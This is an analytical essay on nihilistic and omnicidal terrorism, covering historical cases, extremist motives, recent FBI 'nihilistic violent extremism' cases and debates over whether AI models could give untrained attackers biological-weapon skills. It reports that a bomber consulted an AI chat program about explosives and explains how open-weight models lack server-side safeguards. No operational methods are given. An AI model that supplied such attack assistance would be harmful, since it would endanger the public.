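# Nihilistic terrorism and whether powerful technologies could let small groups carry out mass-casualty attacks

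## What is nihilistic terrorism, and why does technology enter into it?

Nihilistic terrorism is violence against people at large, driven more by hatred of society, humanity or existence than by a programme for what should follow. The term is loose, and specialists disagree about it. In *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, Bennett Clifford (2026) objects that the category US federal authorities introduced in 2025 groups neo-Nazis, extortionists, hackers and mass shooters together. Still, some people do want to kill large numbers of strangers and care little about what happens next.

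People who want to destroy civilisation or humanity have rarely killed many people. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, looked at groups and individuals with this aim and found that their ambitions far exceeded their abilities. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader wanted to start an apocalyptic war and emerge from it as a new Christ. The sect sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for making earthquakes. Its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 or 14 people, depending on the count. Trained virologists and weapons scientists could presumably kill far more people, but they have hardly ever wanted to.

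In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that a sufficiently capable AI model would give a virologist's skill to a disturbed loner who wants to kill but lacks the training and discipline. People with murderous intent have lacked this skill partly because it takes years to acquire, and a tool that shortened those years would weaken that protection.

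Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection to his own argument, which is that the people in question may not want to use a weapon even if it is available to them. A biological attack could well infect the attacker, would not appeal to someone with military fantasies, is hard to aim at particular victims, and might take months of preparation, for which most disturbed people lack the patience. He thinks this is flimsy protection, since motives change and some ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, spent a long time on their plots. He would still bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. The historical record provides little evidence either way, because it covers almost entirely people who never had the option.

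### Violence with an audience

For more than two centuries, people have ordinarily used "terrorism" to mean violence together with intimidation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Terrorism* (2007, revised 2022) adds that terrorists frighten people to get something, usually something political, so their violence is not blind or sadistic. The entry includes the philosopher Igor Primoratz's definition, in which terrorists attack innocent people to intimidate other people into doing what they otherwise would not do.

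Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, made the same observation when they described terrorism as theatre, aimed at the people watching. Their colleague Brian Jenkins said at a Los Alamos meeting in 1975 that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". The remark fairly described a decade in which some bombers telephoned ahead to warn their victims. The Los Angeles Times (2008), recalling the remark, noted that times were already changing.

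Killing everyone does not fit this pattern, because it removes the second group. Kallenborn and Ackerman ask who would be left to hear the message. They suggest that the killer might be addressing God, nature, aliens or some later species, or that intending to send a message might be enough. But it is hard to see how an attacker could intimidate a future species into changing what it does. In the end they drop the requirement for a message and count any extremist violence by people outside government as terrorism, even if some of it is technically mass murder. The Global Terrorism Database, a widely used record of attacks, does not strictly require evidence of a message or of coercion either, while the FBI's definition of terrorism does include an attempt to intimidate or coerce.

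A group that wants concessions has reasons to limit its violence, because it may need sympathisers and it needs a government still able to concede. Those reasons mean little to someone who wants nothing from the survivors, or who wants to kill everyone.

### Four aims that look alike from outside

Plots that resemble one another in method can serve quite different ends, and the end determines how much killing would be enough.

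The classic aim of terrorism is to coerce a government. Many insurgent and separatist movements of the later twentieth century bombed markets and cafés to do this. Coercion requires a functioning government and a frightened public, so past some point more deaths do not help.

Some groups want to collapse society in order to rebuild it, a larger ambition that outsiders easily mistake for pure destruction. Clifford makes this point about No Lives Matter, a neo-Nazi group that federal authorities have classified as nihilistic. Its members want civilisation to fall because they expect white supremacists to prosper in the ruins. RISE, a radical environmental group that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe, went further and hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Its members were omnicidal, meaning they wanted to kill all or nearly all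 human beings, but their plan ruled out any method that would leave the Earth unable to support life.

Some people kill for revenge or fame and want no social change. Those seeking revenge may target only a school or a workplace, or they may want to harm everybody. A killer who wants fame needs some people to survive and take notice. Clifford finds a related motive in 764, an online network whose members extort and abuse minors, largely to gain status with one another. He has seen people tied to such groups brag about being a "terrorist threat" on a level with al-Qaeda.

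Of these aims, only ending humanity has no natural stopping point. The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto Kallenborn and Ackerman cite, called humankind a virus and a cancer that must be removed from the planet. Such talk is much more common than attempts to act on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the small fraction of people who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice.

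People mix these motives, and a single manifesto may express several. But a group's wish for "collapse" is weak evidence that it wants extinction, and an analyst who confuses the two will misjudge which weapons the group would want.

### Where the word "nihilist" came from

Confusion about the word "nihilism" is older than the current debate. Ivan Turgenev made the word famous in Russia with his 1862 novel *Fathers and Sons*, whose young character Bazarov accepts no authority and takes no principle on faith. Bazarov had real counterparts, young educated Russians who trusted science and attacked religion, family custom and traditional morality, mostly in writing. The anarchist writer Voline insisted that their "fierce war" was only literary and verbal, confined to a few reviews and intellectual circles that the censors watched closely.

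Conservatives and the Tsar's government then stretched the name to cover nearly everyone who wanted change. *The Term “Nihilist”* (1887), an article in the American magazine *Century*, complained that the word now applied both to the man who threw a bomb under the Tsar's carriage and to the law-abiding provincial deputy who asked permission to petition the Crown. It argued that the name should be taken no more literally than that of the American party nicknamed the Know Nothings. The article acknowledged that the word suited some people, such as the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin and his followers, and that a few radicals accepted it with pride.

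The bomb-throwers belonged to People's Will, a secret organisation that killed Tsar Alexander II in March 1881. Its *Program of the Executive Committee*, published in January 1880, called for a constituent assembly elected by universal suffrage, popular ownership of the land, self-government for the provinces and peasant communes, and freedom of conscience, speech and the press. It also explained that terrorism, by killing the regime's most hated figures, was meant to break the government's aura of power and show ordinary Russians that resistance was possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the group's members thought it right to assassinate an official only if he was complicit enough in oppression to deserve death and if killing him would contribute substantially to the struggle.

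After the assassination, the group used its Russian name, Narodnaya Volya, and described itself to the European public as a party that had long relied on peaceful persuasion. This was propaganda, but the group's demands were consistent. In April 1881 the British weekly The Spectator reported the terms the group had put to the new Tsar, which included a freely elected assembly, an amnesty for political offences and freedom of speech. In the same paragraph, The Spectator called the group's leaders the Executive Committee of the Nihilists.

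Clifford is therefore right that opponents called the wrong people nihilists. His own description of them as insurrectionary anarchists is not much more accurate, since they called themselves socialists and populists and wanted to hand the state to an elected parliament. The most famous "nihilist terrorists" in history were trying to coerce a government and then replace it, so their actions are poor evidence about people who hate humanity.

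### Skill, tools and who holds them

Arguments about whether technology could give people who want to kill many others the ability to do so depend on a few terms, and people who use those terms loosely tend to misunderstand one another.

A *threat model* is an explicit account of who might attack, with what ability and by what general route. Different attackers call for different defences, just as a bicycle lock that stops a passing opportunist might not stop a gang with power tools. Amodei's threat model is a single person of ordinary ability whom an AI model coaches for weeks or months. Kallenborn and Ackerman think several people acting together would have a much better chance than one person of causing harm on the largest scale, though every member of a group must be willing. Defences against a loner and a sect overlap only in part, since police can infiltrate a sect but not a person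 acting alone.

*Uplift* is how much a tool increases a person's chance of completing a task. Suppose that 10 in 100 first-time bakers make a decent loaf from a cookbook alone, and 30 in 100 do so with an experienced baker on the telephone. The call provides an uplift of 20 percentage points, or a factor of three. A factor of three can sound large even when the increase in percentage points is tiny, as when a chance of one in a million rises to three in a million. Amodei writes that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, AI models may already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. How alarming that is depends on the original likelihood, which he does not give.

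The baker on the telephone helps because much of baking is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in writing. A cookbook can include the instruction to knead until the dough is elastic, but a novice does not yet know what elastic dough feels like. Kallenborn and Ackerman see this as a major obstacle for terrorists, and they judge the risk much lower where a technology requires years of hands-on experience. Amodei replies, in effect, that an AI model is more like technical support than a cookbook, because a user can describe what went wrong and get suggestions for what to try next. Experiments are needed to determine whether coaching in words can substitute for hands-on experience, and much of the disagreement about AI and biology depends on the answer.

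*CBRN weapons* are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are grouped together more for law and policy than for any physical similarity. Each relies on technology that also has peaceful uses, such as dyes, vaccines, medical scans and power stations. This makes the weapons harder to control, particularly in biology, where, as Kallenborn and Ackerman note, useful techniques quickly become ubiquitous. Biological agents, unlike the others, can also reproduce, and contagious ones spread by themselves. The damage therefore need not be limited by how much a small group can do itself, as it is in a bombing.

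An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. A teacher, for example, can put one on a school laptop and translate worksheets offline for years without the developer knowing. The developer can neither monitor what users do with the model nor withdraw it, and the download does not include the safeguards that run on a company's own servers, such as account checks and filters. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of the 2026 edition of an international expert assessment, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace with such models. An earlier update to the same assessment, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, safeguards on a closed model can delay misuse for months, until a downloadable model can do the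 same things.

### Tens, thousands, millions, everyone

"Mass-casualty attack" can mean dozens of victims or millions, and "catastrophe" is vaguer still. Four rough levels, counted in deaths, keep the claims apart.

| Level | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Tens | The Tokyo subway attack of 1995 |
| Thousands | The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people |
| Millions | No terrorist attack so far; severe pandemics have reached this level |
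| All of humanity | No precedent |

The type of weapon does not determine how many people an attack kills. Aum Shinrikyo killed tens of people with a chemical weapon, although it injured far more. The September 11 hijackers used airliners and killed thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that even a nuclear explosion in a large city would be a catastrophe but would not threaten the human species.

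Evidence about one level of harm does not settle questions about another. Amodei fears a biological attack with casualties in the millions. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely, in the near to medium term, to cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. Both views could be correct, since an outbreak could kill millions and leave more than 99 per cent of humanity alive. Natural barriers to the spread of disease, and people's efforts to contain it, make it harder for such an outbreak to cause extinction or global collapse.

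A long run of failed or small attacks is good evidence about what people with those skills and tools could do. It is much weaker evidence about contagious weapons, because an outbreak that does not die out early can keep growing without further help from the attacker. A school shooter's success with a gun also doesn't show that the same person could have made a weapon in a laboratory.

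## Why would anyone want to kill people indiscriminately, or everyone?

Few people want to kill everyone. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) asks who would press a doomsday button if every person on Earth had one. Someone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else dead too. Most violent people don't meet both conditions. Suicide bombers, for example, accept their own death but usually act on behalf of a group they want to survive.

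Most terrorists would not kill everyone even if they could, because their goals require the world to continue. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. Nationalists, separatists and Marxists generally need a homeland to rule or a society to remake. This only loosely limits how far they would go, since a group that wants to keep its own people alive may still want a great many others dead.

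It can also be hard to tell groups that need survivors from groups that want to destroy the world. In one of the two articles, Torres puts the Islamic State among the groups that need survivors, because it wanted Muslim control of the Middle East. In the other, published four months earlier, Torres lists it with the apocalyptic movements that believe the world must be destroyed to be saved. Both descriptions have some basis. The group's followers expected a prophesied battle in a small Syrian town to set off the end of days, but they were also trying to hold and govern territory.

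### Destroying a corrupt world

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ideologies that might lead a whole group to want extinction or the collapse of civilisation. One is "cathartic utopianism", the belief that the present world is so corrupt that it must end before a better one can come. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the Tokyo subway attack, believed this. According to Torres, it expected its members and other people of "great karma" to survive. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) that the sect sought biological weapons for the express purpose of causing extinction.

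The reasoning usually starts from the belief that the world is past reform and that God, or history, is about to end it. Believers expect the deserving to survive in some form, on Earth or elsewhere, so they see the deaths of everyone else as either no loss or part of the plan. Torres cites the terrorism researchers Jessica Stern and J. M. Berger, who argue that apocalyptic groups believe they are fighting the last battle and so don't hold back for fear of offending political constituents.

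Millions of people expect the end of the world and hurt nobody. In a 2010 Pew poll that Torres cites, 41 per cent of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Kallenborn and Ackerman see danger only in the minority who conclude that they must bring about the end themselves, while the rest are content to prepare and wait.

Some groups that preached an imminent end have caused the deaths of their own members. In March 1997, 39 followers of Heaven's Gate, an American religious group, killed themselves in the belief that they would board a spacecraft travelling behind a comet. In Uganda, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God killed 778 people after a prophecy failed and members grew restless. Torres classes both as mass suicide, but describes the Ugandan dead as "slaughtered", which suggests that many of them had not agreed to die. Torres knows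 of no notable group that has wanted both itself and everyone else to die.

### Humanity as the disease

Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss extreme environmentalists who believe that people, or at least their civilisation, must disappear so that the rest of nature can live. Torres explains the reasoning with an analogy. If scientists found that a species of cockroach was causing a mass extinction, people would exterminate it without much debate. Humans are causing a mass extinction, so a radical might conclude that they should be exterminated too.

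Radical environmentalists often start from the claim that a human being is worth no more than any other creature. But equal worth is a reason not to exterminate any species, including humans. To justify killing everyone, a person also has to believe that humans are guilty or don't belong on Earth.

The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto, as Kallenborn and Ackerman quote it, describes humans as an "alien species". Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote the group's conclusion that Gaia, the living Earth, can survive "only through the extinction of the Humans as a species", and its claim that genetic engineering had made this extinction possible. They mention no attempt by the group to carry it out.

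Pentti Linkola, an influential Finnish activist, also wrote that he would press a button and sacrifice himself without hesitating "if it meant millions of people would die". On a planet of eight billion people, that falls well short of a wish for extinction. Other statements are hard to take at face value. In 1989 a contributor to *Earth First! Journal* published an "urgent" request for research into a virus that would kill only humans, whom the writer renamed *Homo shiticus*. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote it as an example of the ideology, and perhaps it is, but it reads at least partly as a joke in bad taste.

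Others in this tradition want to end civilisation but would tolerate survivors. Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", wanted to bring down the industrial system and had no particular wish to exterminate people. James Lee wanted people to stop having children, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. In September 2010, armed with a gun and explosives, Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded programmes about reversing civilisation. Police shot him dead after several hours, when he aimed his gun at a hostage.

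The great majority of environmental movements have been peaceful. Even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members think the planet would be better off without people, rejects violence and coercion and instead asks people not to have children.

### RISE

Two Chicago students, Allen Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, did make plans. They founded a group called RISE in mid-November 1971. *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a case study that describes some of the group's thinking. A police informant recalled that the R, S and E stood for Reconstruction, Society and Extermination, but had forgotten what the I stood for.

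Schwandner kept a six-page manifesto in his apartment, which he began by claiming that mankind was destroying itself and the planet. He argued that the only way to save the environment was to wipe out the human race except for a select few who would live in harmony with nature. He also thought the world would be better if everyone agreed on how to deal with its problems, as a small group of like-minded people presumably would. New members were to choose a partner of the opposite sex, and he reportedly imagined that eight couples would eventually repopulate the Earth.

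Police arrested both founders of RISE on 18 January 1972, when the group was about two months old, and prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to commit murder. The state's attorney, Edward Hanrahan, told reporters that the pair had planned to immunise their own members, then poison water supplies and spread disease. He said the survivors would form the basis of a new "master race" (N.Z. Press Association, *Poison plot alleged*, 1972). Six years later, *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* (Petaque and Braden, 1978) still described the plot as a scheme to create a master race and did not mention the environment, so anyone who knew RISE only from the newspapers might have thought its founders were Nazis.

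Officials disagreed about how far the plot had got. Chicago's water commissioner said there had been "no overt act" and dismissed the story as rumour. The police said one of the two had worked in a hospital laboratory. The hospital said he had only been a volunteer, and that it had ordered him off the premises that month after learning he had tried to get chemicals without permission. Koerner writes that the mainstream press treated the pair as incompetent fools, but according to the case study, they produced some material that could have done serious harm. These accounts are compatible if the two had made something dangerous but had not yet tried to use it.

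The group fell apart with the arrests. Schwandner and Pera skipped bail in March 1972 and reached Cuba, reportedly on a private plane they had hijacked from Jamaica. Pera came home in January 1975, gave himself up and received five years' probation, a light sentence for someone accused of plotting to kill most of humanity. Schwandner apparently never returned. Petaque and Braden, citing six hijackers whom Cuba had expelled, reported that the director of a Cuban prison had beaten him to death in 1974.

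### The benevolent world-exploder

Utilitarians judge actions by the happiness and suffering they produce. Negative utilitarians care more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness, and in the strong form of the view only suffering counts. In 1958 the Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart published a paper against this idea. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive is bound to suffer at some point, and using the weapon would prevent that suffering. If only suffering counts, the ruler therefore has a duty to use it. Smart called a ruler who did so a "benevolent world-exploder".

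Smart thought destroying humanity would clearly be wicked, and concluded that a theory requiring it must be mistaken. Some negative utilitarians respond by weakening the theory, for example by giving happiness some weight or by ruling out killing as a means.

Kallenborn and Ackerman ask whether anyone might act on the idea that Smart raised as an objection. They think the strong view could supply an apparently noble motive for ending humanity, but in 2023 they knew of no violent group that had adopted it. Smart's objection assumes a weapon that kills everyone "instantly and painlessly", and nobody has one, which may help to explain why. A real attack would injure and bereave huge numbers of people, and one that killed nine people in ten would leave the survivors in misery. Torres also expects a negative utilitarian to avoid any weapon likely to increase suffering. Taken strictly, then, the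 doctrine rules out almost every feasible attack, although someone who already wanted to kill might use it as an excuse.

In *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter version of their argument published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Kallenborn and Ackerman advise intelligence agencies to keep some capacity for identifying groups with apocalyptic or negative utilitarian motives. Searching for negative utilitarian beliefs alone would mostly turn up philosophers rather than terrorists.

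### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, for similar reasons. He drove a car bomb to American Reproductive Centers and died when he set it off. The explosion injured four bystanders, all of whom later left hospital, according to the Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti-life ideology charged with helping Palm Springs*. No patients were at the clinic that day and all the embryos survived, KFF Health News reported in *Authorities Say Alleged Calif. IVF Clinic Bomber Was Critical Of Procreation*. A senior FBI official called it possibly the largest bombing scene Southern California had seen, according to PBS News' *FBI investigates explosion at California fertility clinic as an act of terrorism*.

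In a recording, Bartkus allegedly explained, "Basically I'm anti-life," and called in vitro fertilisation more or less the epitome of pro-life ideology, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). Jezebel's *Suspect behind Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing was anti-natalist who condemned procreation* reports that he also called himself a "pro-mortalist" on a website that FBI officials believe he created.

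Antinatalists hold that it is wrong to bring people into existence, often because nobody can consent to being born. Pro-mortalists go further and hold that it is better not to exist, even for people who are already alive. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* conflates the two views in describing the man's motive, but an antinatalist can think that no one should have children and still think that the living have good reason to go on living. The appeal to consent is also an argument against murder, because the victims of a bombing have not agreed to die. Nearly everyone who holds antinatalist or deeply pessimistic views rejects violence, and a person can fully act on antinatalism by not having children.

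Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state, with material support for terrorism. They alleged that he shared Bartkus's views and helped him by sending or paying for about 270 pounds of a chemical used in homemade explosives. Park had posted in an antinatalist forum on Reddit for nearly a decade, and in 2016 he wrote about recruiting others to a movement he described as hopeful. Relatives told investigators that he had made pro-mortalist remarks since high school. In January and February 2025 he spent two weeks at Bartkus's home, where, the complaint alleges, the two men were "running experiments" in the garage.

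According to the Justice Department, records from an AI chat program showed that three days before Park arrived, Bartkus was researching how to make powerful explosions. The department did not say what answers he got or whether they made any difference. He also had Park's alleged help, so the records do not show that he needed the program.

Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing. The Los Angeles Times (2025), citing an FBI affidavit, reported that Polish authorities detained him and that he tried to harm himself when they confronted him. After his deportation, federal agents arrested him in New York. He died in custody within weeks, Straight Arrow News reported in *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*, so the allegations against him never went to trial.

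Bartkus's beliefs were about all human life, but he targeted a fertility clinic. Bilal Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, said investigators believed that his ideology explained this choice. That makes the attack less indiscriminate than the slogan "anti-life" might suggest. The FBI said he had "nihilistic ideations". Mary Ellen O'Toole, a retired FBI profiler, explained the phrase in FEDagent's *FBI: Palm Springs Bombing an Act of Terrorism* as a preoccupation with themes such as violence, despair, isolation or loneliness, which would describe a great many unhappy people.

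### Revenge, delusion, despair and fame

Many people who kill strangers have no theory about humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that among eight billion people, at least a handful are almost certain to decide that exterminating everyone would solve their problems. Depression, trauma, a delusion or a private system of belief might lead them to that conclusion. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't estimate how many people have the thought or separate those who keep it from those who give it up. Children can have such wishes too, and most outgrow them. In *The desire to end the world*, a forum post about where these wishes come from, the writer recalls hating kindergarten and dreaming that a nuclear war would destroy it.

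Private motives are common even where attackers choose unusual weapons. *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies from around 2000, describes a survey of chemical and biological incidents in which only 25 per cent had links to political motives. Criminals, people with psychosis, disgruntled employees and others were responsible for the rest. The survey included threats and attempts to acquire materials, so it is better evidence of who is drawn to such weapons than of who can use them.

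Revenge can be aimed at specific targets. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, had fought his town for years over zoning and owed thousands of dollars in fines. In June 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer through the town for more than two hours, knocking down buildings, and then shot himself. Nobody else died, and some residents who sympathised with him said he had taken care not to hurt anyone. Torres wonders what would happen if a man like this held a grudge against civilisation instead of a town. The question is reasonable, but Heemeyer's grudge was against his town, and there is no sign that more powerful tools would have extended it to anyone else.

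Torres also calls Heemeyer delusional, because he believed God had asked him to do it. He may have been, although many religious people speak of their duties in similar terms. Forensic psychiatrists distinguish a delusion from an "extreme overvalued belief", which others in the person's subculture share and which the person relishes, defends and holds more and more rigidly. Doctors can treat delusions, but an overvalued belief is not an illness, and specialists think it drives terrorists more often than delusion does. Bartkus's views, which others online shared, look more like an overvalued belief than a delusion.

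Most people in despair are no danger to others, and may not be a danger to themselves, but some who decide to die also decide to kill other people. Adam Lanza killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012 and then killed himself. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine the same impulse leading to a murder-suicide whose victim is all of humanity. That is far more extreme than attacking a school, and they give no example of anyone who has gone that far.

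Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, wanted their attack to be as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing four years earlier. They planted propane bombs in a cafeteria with 488 students in it, but the bombs failed to go off, so the death toll understates how many people they meant to kill. Torres believes they would have pressed a doomsday button, because nothing could better show their tormentors who was in charge. But killing everyone would have left no tormentors alive to see it. Bartkus also seems to have wanted an audience, since he tried to livestream his bombing. People who want an audience might kill as many as they could reach but still have a reason not to kill everyone, though a killer in a rage may not think that far ahead.

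### How many people have to agree?

Kallenborn and Ackerman are somewhat reassured that killing everyone would probably require a group, since in most cases all its members would have to share that aim. People join ordinary terrorist groups for many reasons, including family loyalty, romance and thrills, but hardly anyone would help end the world for those reasons. Members would need a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for killing everyone.

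The RISE case supports them. Schwandner wanted sixteen members and had about two months before the arrests. The case study mentions an informant, and the police said conversations about the plot were among their grounds for the arrests, so recruiting probably exposed the group. Park, if the allegations were true, had spent nearly ten years in a forum full of people who thought birth was a misfortune, but the case against him names only one partner.

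The larger sects fit less well. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that cults often coerce their members, and the 778 people who died in Uganda can hardly all have shared their leaders' wishes. A leader who can coerce followers needs a few loyal people who know the aim and many more who obey, give money or do technical work without knowing what it is for. A fair number of leaders in the past have had such a loyal inner circle. Heaven's Gate is a different kind of counterexample, since 39 people did come to share an extreme belief and act on it together, although they harmed no one outside the group.

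The internet has also made like-minded people easier to find. Bartkus spent much of his time in online chat rooms, and the Palm Springs police chief, Andy Mills, said that people there "had to have known" and should have told the police. If Mills is right, those people helped Bartkus by keeping quiet, whether or not they shared his aim.

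## Who is committing nihilistic violence today, and does the label fit?

In March 2025, two months before the Palm Springs bombing, the FBI used a new official category, "nihilistic violent extremism" (NVE), in a search warrant application in the case of Nikita Casap, a 17-year-old from Waukesha, Wisconsin. The FBI defines NVE offenders as people who commit crimes to further political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish to make it collapse by spreading indiscriminate chaos and destruction. The bureau had used the term in court only once before, according to Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, a May 2025 article that welcomed the term.

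Casap shot his mother and stepfather around 11 February 2025 and lived with their bodies for two weeks. He then drove off with $14,000 in cash and his stepfather's gun, and police arrested him in Kansas. Investigators believed he killed his parents to get the money and freedom he needed to assassinate President Trump. Sherman (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes a document on Casap's phone about starting a revolution to "save the white race".

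Casap's plan never came close to working. He first thought of attaching a rifle to a drone, then of dropping explosives from one and escaping by ship to Ukraine. He sent $8,700 in bitcoin to a contact who had offered to sell him the equipment, but the offer was a scam and there was no drone and no explosives, according to AP's *Wisconsin man who killed his parents to fund Trump assassination attempt*. He pleaded guilty to both murders, told the court "I thought I was part of a revolution," and was sentenced to life without parole on 5 March 2026, according to Court TV's *Judge shows no mercy for Nikita Casap at sentencing for parents’ murders* (2026).

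He is an odd fit for the category his case introduced. He told agents he wouldn't have cared how many people around Trump got hurt, but he had a political target, a racial cause and an idea of what should follow the attack.

### Blackmailers, neo-Nazis and fans of mass killers

The FBI applies the label to several networks whose members meet in the same online spaces, particularly a sprawling collection of chat groups known as "The Com".

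Members of 764, the network that prosecutors most often call nihilistic, befriend teenagers on gaming and social media platforms, then push them to make sexual images, hurt family pets, cut themselves or even kill themselves. Members demand photos and videos, which they share with one another or use for further blackmail (Levine, Thomas and Bruggeman, 2025, *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'*). Most victims are between 10 and 17. Some become abusers and recruiters themselves, and many offenders are hardly older than the people they abuse. The two alleged leaders whom US authorities arrested in April 2025 were 20 and 21. *A Terrorism of Vengeance* (Ware, 2025) mentions a 12-year-old in Wisconsin who belonged to a 764 subgroup called "Suicide Hill" and was arrested over several arson attacks.

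No Lives Matter and Maniacs Murder Cult are neo-Nazi groups whose members are accelerationists, people who try to hasten the collapse of society through violence. They call themselves misanthropic rather than nihilistic. They share online spaces with 764 but don't necessarily share its interests. Clifford reports that in 2024 No Lives Matter publicly repudiated 764 for caring too much about satanism and paedophilia and too little about neo-Nazi accelerationism.

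Most members of the True Crime Community subculture only listen to podcasts, watch documentaries and discuss criminal cases. On its fringe, people treat mass killers as celebrities, draw fan art of them and study their attacks in detail. Some go on to imitate the attacks, usually at a school.

PERIL, an American research lab that studies extremism, has tried to measure how these scenes differ. Its *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026) covers 214 incidents, from blackmail to murder. Of the 47 linked to the True Crime Community, 64 per cent targeted a school and 13 per cent involved sextortion, or blackmail over sexual images. Of the 120 linked to gore, the videos of real deaths and injuries that 764 members trade for status, 18 per cent targeted a school and 52 per cent involved sextortion.

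Only 21 incidents had links to both scenes, but they accounted for 28 per cent of all the deaths. With so few incidents, one or two very deadly attacks could account for much of that share, though it makes sense that someone who admires mass killers and has got used to watching people die would be unusually dangerous. Two-thirds of the 21 incidents involved a juvenile perpetrator.

### How many cases are there?

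FBI officials have given figures from 250 to 1,700, mostly because they were counting different things.

The smallest count dates from May 2025, when the FBI had 250 open investigations into 764. Ware and NCITE (2025), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, later gave the same figure for NVE as a whole. That probably applies the figure too broadly, since the FBI treats 764 as only one part of the category, as a spokesman explained in The Daily Wire's *FBI sees dramatic increase in arrests of nihilistic violent extremism individuals*.

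The largest figure covers all domestic terrorism. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, "a large chunk" of them into nihilistic violent extremism (NVE), but did not say how large. *FBI’s Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (Phillips, 2025) also reports a "300% increase" in cases opened that year compared with the same time a year before. It is unclear whether that meant NVE or all domestic terrorism. The journalist Ken Klippenstein takes it to mean the latter (Klippenstein, in *Pre-Teen Terrorists*). Patel's written *Statement of Kash Patel* (2025) contains neither number.

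In either case, the 300 per cent refers to new cases, not the total. The total had fallen since the end of fiscal year 2022, when it was about 2,700, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats.

Newer figures are higher. By December 2025 the FBI had more than 350 investigations into 764 and related groups, according to NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025). In May 2026 it was investigating more than 450 people in such networks, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). The most recent count for the whole category is from November 2026, when FBI deputy director Christopher Raia told a House committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending NVE cases. The news agency IANS (2026) reported that this was up about 85 per cent since the start of the year. If the percentage refers to pending cases, the FBI began 2026 with roughly 800.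 That would fit Patel's "large chunk" of 1,700 and suggest that the figures of 250 and 350 covered only part of the category.

None of these numbers counts attackers. Some of the growth may also come from the NVE label itself, because agents can now apply it to cases they would once have treated as child exploitation or white supremacism. NCITE reviewed federal cases and found more than two dozen arrests from before the label existed that would have qualified for it. The growth may also reflect the FBI's priorities. Patel (2026), in *Statement of Kash Patel*, named nihilistic and anarchist extremists as the greatest domestic extremist threat, and agents presumably look harder for the threats their director ranks highest.

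Relabelling is unlikely to explain all of the increase. PERIL applies the same rules to all incidents since 2014, and its *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026) lists eight plots and attacks worldwide in 2023 and 69 in 2026 up to mid-November. Older cases are harder to find because fewer reporters were looking for these connections, but an undercount would have to be very large to produce that difference.

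### Minneapolis and San Diego

On 27 August 2025, a 23-year-old fired on children and parishioners at Mass in Annunciation Catholic Church in Minneapolis, which also serves as a school. The attacker killed two children and injured at least 17 other people, according to NCITE's count two days later.

The attacker left plenty of writing, which suggests several possible motives. The guns and gear were covered with the names of earlier killers, including the perpetrators of the Sandy Hook school shooting, the massacre of women at the École Polytechnique in Montreal, and the Pittsburgh synagogue attack. An analyst could cite that list as evidence of misogyny or white supremacism. Ware adds that the attacker's material contained threats against Trump. The attacker had also once belonged to the parish. In a farewell letter, the attacker described a "twisted mind" and a wish, held "for years", to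 carry out a final act against the world.

The killers on the list have little in common except that they murdered a lot of people, so "nihilistic" is a fair description of the attack in the ordinary sense. The attack fits the FBI's definition less well, because that definition requires a political, social or religious goal and a desire for society to collapse, and NCITE identifies neither in its account of the writings.

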